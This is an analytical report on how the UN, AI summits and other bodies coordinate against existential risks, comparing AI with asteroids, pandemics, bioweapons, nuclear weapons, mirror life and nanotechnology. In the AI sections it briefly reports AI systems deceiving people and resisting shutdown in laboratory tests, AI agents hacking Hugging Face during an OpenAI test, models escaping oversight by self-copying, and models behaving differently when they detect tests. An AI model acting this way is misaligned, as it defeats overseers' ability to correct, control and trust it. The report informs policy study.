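The Panel assesses evidence about the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It does not recommend policies, set standards or test models, and it has no right to enter laboratories. The co-chairs defended this limited role when they launched their preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In the United Nations transcript of the briefing, Ressa describes the work as "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive by design", and says this makes it usable in Washington and Beijing as well as Manila. Bengio argues that recommendations would politicise the Panel and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence.

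One reporter asked what the Panel would do to keep its warning from becoming another framework that nobody enforces. Another asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, which he called one of the most pressing issues in the field. The co-chairs told both that their job was to supply facts and that policy was a matter for member states.

This division of labour has advantages. A government that dislikes a recommendation can use it as a reason to dismiss the science too, and 40 people from 37 countries are more likely to agree on evidence than on regulation. But the Panel cannot tell governments which precautions would be adequate, even where its members have a view. The third test, judging the optimal amount of risk reduction, involves weighing costs and benefits, which the Panel leaves to others.

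Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, and that the most contested findings required the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A text that 40 experts can all accept is hard to dismiss as alarmist, but it is a poor guide to the worst that could happen, because extinction risk is among the field's most contested questions. A government that treated the report as a central estimate would probably underrate the extreme risks.

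### Catastrophe and loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. On loss of control, UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that science cannot guarantee that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will obey instructions, that cases in which they have not are accumulating, and that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Ressa added at the launch that AI systems had deceived people and resisted shutdown in laboratory settings.

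In a United Nations press release, Bengio said that scientists could not rule out catastrophic harm as AI capabilities increase, whether from AI acting on its own or from malicious users. This is weaker than a forecast of catastrophe and gives no probability. Such uncertainty is still strange for an industry, since regulators of aircraft or medicines normally expect the maker to demonstrate safety before the public is exposed to the product.

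The co-chairs have gone further than the Panel. In the same press release, Ressa described the risks to "our species" as too high. Bengio, speaking for himself, told the Security Council in September 2025, five months before the Panel existed, that AI could end up irreversibly outside anyone's control and put all of humanity at risk. That outcome would meet Bostrom's definition, and Bengio argued for planning against it even if the probability was small.

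The Panel also describes what it calls an evidence dilemma. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well, but the evidence is not keeping pace with the technology. According to the press release, by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This is close to Bostrom's point about trial and error. The Panel's own timetable shows the difficulty. Its figures ran only to May 2026, which Ressa said already felt like a while ago, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. In the meantime, it can publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects.

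Loss of control takes up only part of the report, which covers seven areas, including education, the economy, human rights and child safety. For most governments, these are more immediate concerns. A country with little computing power and few AI specialists may reasonably worry more about missing out on AI's benefits than about losing control of it. The report's breadth probably helped the Panel win support in the General Assembly, but it also leaves less room for extreme risks.

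### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Ressa told reporters that prescriptions would come the following week, when the Panel presented its report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres said that the Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action" and told governments not to wait.

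The Dialogue's mandate is much more modest. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, it is a platform to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". Its stated aims are to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The Panel leaves policy to the Dialogue, but the Dialogue can't adopt binding rules, so policy decisions remain with individual states.

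El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, civil society groups and members of the public had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations. The programme had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gaps between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Any member state could attend, as could companies and campaign groups that had registered.

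Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities at the meeting, according to the IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute that follows UN negotiations. (Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that governments would agree never to allow.) Participants emphasised scientific collaboration as a basis for dealing with trust, equity and access. They had no treaty text to consider, and the Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. Regular meetings are valuable for states that take no part in the main AI negotiations, but they do little to restrain a laboratory that is about to build something dangerous.

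### The Security Council and the American refusal

The Security Council is the one UN body that could, in principle, order such a laboratory's government to act. Its decisions bind all member states, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are permanent members, so the Council cannot impose rules on either against its will.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, convened a debate on 24 September 2025. Mishra reports in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* that Guterres asked governments to keep human control over the use of force, build coherent global rules, protect the integrity of information and help poorer countries gain access to AI. He wanted a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and insisted that people must make any decision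 to use nuclear weapons.

Bengio raised the subject of verification, which is closer to Bostrom's fifth test. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he tells the Council that countries may not trust one another, so any agreement on AI has to be verifiable, as nuclear agreements were. He says that researchers are working on software and hardware methods for this, and refers the Council to a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers. The methods were still at the research stage, and states would need them before they could write an enforceable agreement.

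The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, opposed such an agreement and said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (quoted in Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Many other speakers at the debate, including the South Korean president and Britain's deputy prime minister, had called for formal controls on military uses. The Global Dialogue held its opening session in the General Assembly the next day and, Klare notes, excluded military questions.

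A year later the gap had widened. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, describes the Assembly's opening week from the standpoint of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. On Monday 21 September the Panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for AI to stay under human control. On Tuesday Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of the technology, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

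On Wednesday 23 September the Council heard from three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Altman and Amodei, who lead two of the most advanced American developers, were asking for more coordination than their president would accept. Common testing standards would leave each government to decide what to do about a model that failed. Aguirre welcomed the calls but thought them insufficient, and wanted every country to license AI systems and halt the most dangerous work, including work on AI that improves itself.

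The American objection does not describe the Panel or the Dialogue very well, since neither can control anything. The co-chairs had said repeatedly that regulation belongs to member states, and Ressa told reporters that governments are in charge of their own nations. The objection is more understandable if it is about what might come later, because a country that leads in a valuable technology has a lot to lose from rules written by nearly 200 states, most of which build no frontier AI. Bostrom expected holdouts to behave this way, and the United States is the country whose participation matters most.

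### The two routes and the five tests

The UN's general risk reports are broad enough in scope, but they never separate dangers that humanity could survive from those it could not. The Panel on AI deals with catastrophic harm and loss of control as part of a much wider programme. The UN still has no body dedicated specifically to existential risk.

The UN has a better mechanism for sharing costs than most institutions. Its scale of contributions reflects each member's capacity to pay, which is close to the fair shares that Bostrom wanted, but members don't always pay. At the July launch of the Panel's report, Guterres explained that the rules had required the UN to return unspent money that it had never received, because some states had not paid their dues. The General Assembly had changed those rules the day before, on a trial basis. In 2025, he had proposed voluntary funding to help developing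 countries with AI, which makes free riding easy.

The amount of risk reduction is harder to judge. A survey or scientific assessment reduces risk only if someone acts on it. The Panel could be valuable if it persuades governments to take precautions earlier than they otherwise would, and since it needs only 40 experts and a small staff, it would not have to change many decisions to be worthwhile. After only a few months, there is no good evidence either way. The Global Risk Report has been out longer, and its clearest results so far are a team on misinformation, a plan for procedures and a second report.

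The United States, China and nearly every other state belong to the UN, but membership is not enough if either country rejects UN rules on AI. According to UN News' summary of the Panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Rules accepted by every state except the United States would cover a quarter of that computing power, or a tenth if China stayed out as well.

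Neither route includes verification with enforcement. Governments give the Panel no reports it could check, and they face no penalty for ignoring its findings. The advisory body foresaw in 2024 that a stronger institution might be needed if the dangers grew. By September 2026 the Panel was warning that safeguards were breaking down, but creating that institution would require governments' consent, and the government with most of the computing power had just refused.

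## Coordination on asteroids, disease and nuclear war

States were working together against several of the dangers on Bostrom's 2002 list long before they began meeting about AI. Some of their arrangements are binding and others only advisory, so whether AI came first depends on legal force as well as dates. Mirror life, which alarmed biologists in 2024, and the self-replicating machines in Bostrom's example are closer comparisons to advanced AI because nobody has produced them yet.

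### Asteroids

Two groups coordinate the response to asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and research centres that find asteroids and calculate their orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to plan how a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) grew slowly out of the UN's space committee. The committee set up an action team on near-Earth objects in 2001, the year of Bostrom's talk in Palo Alto, and a working group followed in 2007 (IAWN, 2014). The committee and its two subcommittees work by consensus, so a single objection could have stopped the plan. The working group recommended the two bodies in February 2013, the committee endorsed them in June, and the General Assembly did so in December (Johnson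 and Drolshagen, 2015, *IAWN/SMPAG Report*). IAWN's organisers first met on 13 and 14 January 2014.

On 15 February 2013, while delegates were meeting in Vienna, a meteor about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The explosion made politicians take more interest, but experts had already been preparing the plan for twelve years.

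Neither body has any legal power. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) traces both to resolution 68/75 of 11 December 2013, in which the General Assembly merely welcomed the recommendations. No state has to search the sky, share its data or pay for a spacecraft. Members of the network sign a statement of intent and cover their own costs. They have, however, agreed in advance on when to act:

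| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| SMPAG starts planning a mission | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Countries at risk start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

The first real use of these rules was for an asteroid that a telescope in Chile spotted on 27 December 2024. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), a notice sent to SMPAG's chair and the UN's space office on 29 January, put the chance of a collision at 1.3 per cent. In mid-February the figure reached 3.1 per cent, which Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032* describes as NASA's highest ever for an asteroid of that size. Two days later it had fallen to 0.28 per cent. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025)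 closed the alert on 24 February with a probability of 0.004 per cent. Astronomers then checked whether the asteroid might hit the Moon, and IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that new observations ruled this out in March 2026.

Astronomers had expected the rise and sudden fall. Detlef Koschny, SMPAG's chair, told Scientific American that the probability grows as the uncertainty shrinks, until the region of possible positions no longer includes the Earth. If those positions evenly fill a strip, the chance of a hit is the Earth's width, about 12,700 kilometres, divided by the strip's length. A chance of 1.3 per cent corresponds to a strip about 980,000 kilometres long, and 3.1 per cent to one of about 410,000. Each new observation shortens the strip and raises the probability, unless it shows that the Earth is outside the strip, which drops the probability almost to zero. The real calculation does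 not treat every position as equally likely, but the probability changes in the same way.

The system worked well. Three centres, one at NASA and two in Italy, calculated the orbit and reached similar results, and the public could follow the figures. The possible impact sites lay in a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. European and US agencies did most of the work, even though the band missed Europe and the mainland United States. This fits Barrett's category of "single best effort", in which a few capable states protect everyone else.

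A deflection mission would be a much harder test. If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid too weakly, the point of impact would move along the band from one country to another, and the second country might well object. SMPAG could offer advice, but it has no authority to decide between the two countries.

The asteroid was also far too small to be an existential risk. Astronomers estimated its width at 40 to 90 metres, enough to devastate a city. Bostrom thought that extinction would probably take an object more than a kilometre across, and that one of this size hits the Earth about once in half a million years, a chance of 0.02 per cent per century. Surveys have since found over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids that large, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. That leaves a chance below about 0.002 per cent per century, excluding comets, which can arrive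 with little warning. But American telescopes did most of this work, and the surveys had passed 90 per cent by about 2011, before either body existed, so most of the reduction in existential risk from asteroids came without an international framework.

### Pandemics

According to Bostrom, measures against ordinary epidemics, such as monitoring, stockpiling medicines and practising emergency quarantines, would also reduce the existential risk from natural or engineered disease. On that view, a health treaty with no reference to extinction can still contribute to the framework he called for in 2002.

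The most important binding rules are the International Health Regulations, whose present version took effect in June 2007. They require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of identifying an event that could become an international health emergency, but they contain no penalty for governments that fail to do so.

COVID-19 led governments to decide in December 2021 to negotiate something stronger, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but as of December 2026 it was not in force. Governments cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex, and it takes effect only after sixty of them have ratified it. It also gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, or to change national laws.

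The annex would have countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending WHO its samples of bird flu because it expected foreign companies to use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. It was acting as a holdout, but its complaint was reasonable. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

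Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. In September they were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by a network that campaigns for developing countries. Some delegations thought too much was at stake to hurry. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both halves of the exchange (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

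Even if governments meet that date, the first signature will come more than five years after the decision to negotiate. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026. Its absence would reduce the scheme's reliable supply of vaccines, but the Agreement would still be useful because better surveillance in other countries protects everyone, including Americans.

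### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention now covers 189 states (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), but still has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, an original member, ran an enormous secret weapons programme for much of the convention's first two decades. Western governments learned its scale mainly from defectors.

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, and would have allowed visits to them and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research. In December they proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference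 reviewing the convention adjourned for a year. The rejection and the adjournment both came between Bostrom's talk and the publication of his paper.

The American objection had some merit. A factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so inspectors can learn much less from counting and weighing materials than they can with plutonium. But imperfect inspections might still have made a programme on the Soviet scale harder to hide.

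The convention got an office, the Implementation Support Unit, instead of an inspectorate. The unit opened in 2006 with three staff, and in 2022 governments agreed to add a fourth. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons, which carries out inspections, employs about 500 people.

Governments also set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, including through compliance and verification measures. After its August 2026 session, the group had only five days of negotiation left, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but remained divided over transfers of materials and technology. Some wanted to make transfers for peaceful purposes easier, while others wanted to remain free to refuse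 them. The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027, where governments will still have to agree on them, so a verification system is some way off. The last attempt to create one failed a quarter of a century ago.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear material has the most developed inspection system of any hazard on Bostrom's list. States declare what they hold, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the records by counting and weighing the material. They also seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. The agency aims to notice if a state diverts enough material for one bomb, which it takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, the agency tries to detect the diversion within about a month.

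Checking declared material is not enough if a state has undeclared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were checking its declared stocks. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access but applies only in states that accept it.

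In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report such cases to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions in this one, but North Korea still has its weapons. Inspection makes cheating slower and riskier and gives other governments time to respond, but it cannot ensure that they respond effectively.

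The IAEA also has little control over the arsenals that matter most for human survival, because the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons to its inspectors. Separate treaties, starting in 1972, have sought to limit the two largest arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. Together with unilateral cuts, these treaties helped to reduce the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. That is one of the largest measurable reductions in any existential danger, though the remaining warheads could still cause an existential catastrophe.

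The last treaty in the series was New START, which took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball criticises President Trump for not trying to negotiate a successor and for turning down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the limits in the meantime. The American government wanted a new agreement that included China. By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the two sides had no dialogue and Russia saw no point in further proposals.

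The American position has some merit, because a treaty between two countries does not limit the growing arsenal of a third. But giving up existing limits before agreeing on better ones left all three countries without any limits.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration would not force countries to comply. The three leaders repeated a statement their governments had made with Britain and France in 2022, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Kimball notes that the 2022 statement went further because it included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The same five countries have held a formal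 dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, with no tangible results on disarmament.

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/238, which created an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the local effects of a nuclear war and its effects on the global climate, agriculture and economies. France, Russia and Britain opposed it. The UN's previous study of the subject dated from the late 1980s. Bostrom had listed uncertainty about the climatic effects among his reasons for taking the risk of extinction from nuclear war seriously. The panel is due to report in 2027. Like the Panel on AI, which the Assembly created in August 2025, it can inform governments but has no power over them.

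UN bodies now also describe these weapons in terms close to Bostrom's. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* that biological, chemical and nuclear weapons all pose existential risks. That claim is hard to defend for chemical weapons, which do not spread by themselves and would have to reach almost everyone on Earth.

### Mirror life

Mirror life does not exist yet, whereas nuclear weapons existed before anyone tried to control them. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals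 and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science* (described in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror cells. Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might manage it in ten to thirty years (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the American research organisation RAND). The UN's Scientific Advisory Board noted in March 2026 that several of the necessary parts, including mirror enzymes, already exist (quoted by BBC Science Focus).

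Most of the international response so far has been advice. In a brief quoted by UNU (the United Nations University), the UN board warns that in some scenarios mirror life could be "a catastrophic threat to humanity", but it rates the risk from individual mirror molecules as low. A ban on all mirror chemistry would rule out these molecules, which could make useful medicines that last longer in the body. It is harder to decide what to prohibit among components that would bring scientists closer to making a living mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would prohibit mirror versions of ribosomes, which cells use to make proteins.

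UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Scientists at a 2025 conference signed a statement saying that nobody should create it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Neither text is binding, and Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

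The United States has done more. In July 2026 its government announced a policy restricting gain-of-function research, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. This research gives organisms new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The policy denies federal money to seven kinds of dangerous biological research, including work on mirror life, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for new life science grants for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the policy as a whole could turn out either too loose or too strict. Others feared that its vague wording would discourage useful work on infectious disease.

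This response came nineteen months after the warning, which was fast for something that may be decades away. Scientists had also acted early in 2012, when they paused some bird flu research for 60 days after experiments suggested that someone could make the virus more transmissible, and government rules followed (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But funding rules apply only to researchers who seek that funding. Congress would have to pass a new law to control privately funded research, and as of September 2026 no government had banned mirror-life research by law. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents whatever their origin, so it prohibits making a mirror bacterium as a weapon. It does not prohibit making one for peaceful research, although an accidental release could be just as dangerous.

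### Nanotechnology

The self-replicating machines in section 9.2, which Bostrom used to argue for a framework, are the closest parallel to mirror life, since both could in principle multiply in the wild. Yet governments have given this hazard the least attention.

The International Organization for Standardization set up a technical committee on nanotechnology in 2005, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, created a working party on manufactured nanomaterials in 2006. They deal with matters such as how to measure tiny particles and test whether those in sunscreens or coatings are toxic. Neither regulates self-replicating machines, and there appears to be no treaty or agency that does. The nearest thing to a set of rules came from the Foresight Institute, which hosted Bostrom in 2001. It first published voluntary guidelines in 2000, in which it told developers not to build replicators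 that could reproduce in a natural environment.

No international agency inspects for dangerous nanotechnology, most likely because the danger has not come any closer. Nobody has built the kind of general-purpose assembler Bostrom described, and many chemists doubt that one is possible. In 2004 Drexler himself argued that factories using nanotechnology would not need machines that copy themselves in the wild. An agency would have had nothing to inspect, so funding one would have been a poor use of money. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that states cannot cooperate, though it means that nobody has tried the arrangement Bostrom had most clearly in mind.

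### How these arrangements compare

The table applies the five tests to each hazard as matters stood in early December 2026.

| Hazard | Scope | Cost-sharing | Amount of risk reduction | Inclusion | Verification with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Includes the largest | Voluntary; the US pays most | Large, mostly before 2014 | Main space agencies | Open data; no power to order a mission |
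| Pandemics | Indirect | Still under negotiation | Unclear | Nearly all states, but the US has left WHO | Duty to report, no penalties |
| Biological weapons | Includes the worst cases | Members share a very small budget | Unclear | 189 states | No inspectors |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Shared for the IAEA | Large since the 1980s, now stalled | Four nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strong for civilian material, none for the largest arsenals |
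| Mirror life | Yes | None | Some restraint in research | No binding agreement | Loss of US federal funding only |
| Nanotechnology | Voluntary guidelines only | None | None measurable | No agreement | None |

Efforts to reduce the risks from asteroids and nuclear weapons have had the best results. The United States could find most large asteroids without anyone's permission, whereas cutting nuclear stockpiles depended heavily on agreement between two rivals that could each check much of what the other did. Progress on those cuts stopped when the rivals no longer wanted to agree. Neither success required a body responsible for existential risk in general.

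The dates also rule out any claim that AI was the first of these dangers to bring states together:

| Arrangement | Date | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Founded in 1957 | Binding inspection agreements with most states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force since 1975 | Binding ban without verification |
| International Health Regulations | Present version in force since 2007 | Binding duty to report |
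| New START | In force from 2011 to 2026 | Expired |
| IAWN and SMPAG | Began work in 2014 | None |
| UN panel on nuclear war | Created in December 2024 | Advisory |
| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted in May 2025 | Not yet in force |
| UN Panel on AI | Created in August 2025 | Advisory |

Among the dangers that were still largely hypothetical when Bostrom wrote, AI was the first for which governments created a group of new international institutions. They held their first AI summit in November 2023, before they had a panel on nuclear war or a Pandemic Agreement, and a year before scientists warned about mirror life. None of the new institutions was yet a treaty like those that had governed nuclear and biological weapons since the 1970s.

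## The AI summits from Bletchley Park onwards

Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The series has no treaty, permanent staff or fixed membership, so each host chooses the subject and the guests. Every summit has produced a political declaration that creates no legal duties. The fourth declaration had three times as many endorsements as the first but omitted its warning about catastrophe.

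| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

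### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participating governments warned that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that AI systems might not do what people want.

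The Bletchley Declaration warns of catastrophic harm from AI but does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Humanity can recover from many catastrophes, so the governments stopped short of Bostrom's subject, although the declaration does mention loss of control, which is one way that AI could cause an existential disaster. Much of the warning's weight came from the American and Chinese signatures, since those two countries were developing most of the leading models.

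Governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies to deal with them and meet again in 2024. They accepted that their approaches might differ, so a country could honour the declaration without changing any of its laws.

A smaller group met on the second day. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement published by the UK government, lists ten countries, the EU and the main Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not China. The participants agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release, and Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes for this purpose. Governments also commissioned an expert report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. It has appeared in full twice and is the clearest example of governments keeping a summit promise.

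### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on the second. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

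The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories about what could go wrong. Their examples of severe risk included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They wanted to define the capability thresholds at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took adequate precautions. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries aimed to develop proposals with companies and researchers for discussion before the next summit, in France.

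Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

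Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would explain how the company assessed severe risks, the threshold at which it would consider them intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, which is more than any government has promised at any of the four summits.

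### How well the companies complied

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They describe frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories in Seoul and from Nvidia and Magic, which joined later. They do not describe one from the other six original signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

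The frameworks differ greatly in quality. The table compares what six companies had committed to do at their highest risk level, or if their thresholds were crossed, according to Bengio and colleagues' summary of the documents at the end of 2025.

| Company | Highest level or threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Halt development until safeguards meet its standard |
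| Meta | Critical risk | Stop development |
| Naver | High risk | Do not deploy |
| Amazon | Model could cause significant public harm if misused | No public deployment without suitable safeguards |
| Nvidia | Top score on a five-point scale | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee such as its own ethics committee |
| xAI | Set scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities | Stronger safeguards in high-risk scenarios |

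OpenAI's and Meta's rules match the Seoul promise fairly closely. Nvidia's top level requires a committee's approval, and the summary includes no point at which work must stop. xAI's use of public tests is a weakness, because models can often detect tests and may behave differently during them. Anthropic had a detailed system of safety levels but had not yet defined the fourth level or any above it.

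The companies also disagreed about which dangers to include. Most covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. xAI and Naver listed loss of control by name, and Google included misalignment, in which a system's behaviour conflicts with what people intended. Cohere concentrated on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. A company could prevent all of these serious harms and still build a system that nobody could control.

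The frameworks have affected what some companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold. The Seoul summit was only partly responsible, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks in 2023. It probably made more difference to companies without one.

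Publication is also the easiest part of the commitments to check. It is much harder to know in advance whether a company would abandon a profitable model. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. They also found little evidence of how well risk management works in practice, partly because companies report few incidents.

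### Paris, February 2025

France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, gives priority to wider access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Its supporters announced a platform for AI projects in the public interest, a network to study how AI affects employment and an observatory on AI's energy use.

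The signatories gave safety one short paragraph, in which they praised the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to the integrity of information. They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned to discuss, so the main intergovernmental promise from Seoul lapsed after nine months.

The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). He argued that regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (Gizmodo, *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*). He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments, a remark clearly aimed at China.

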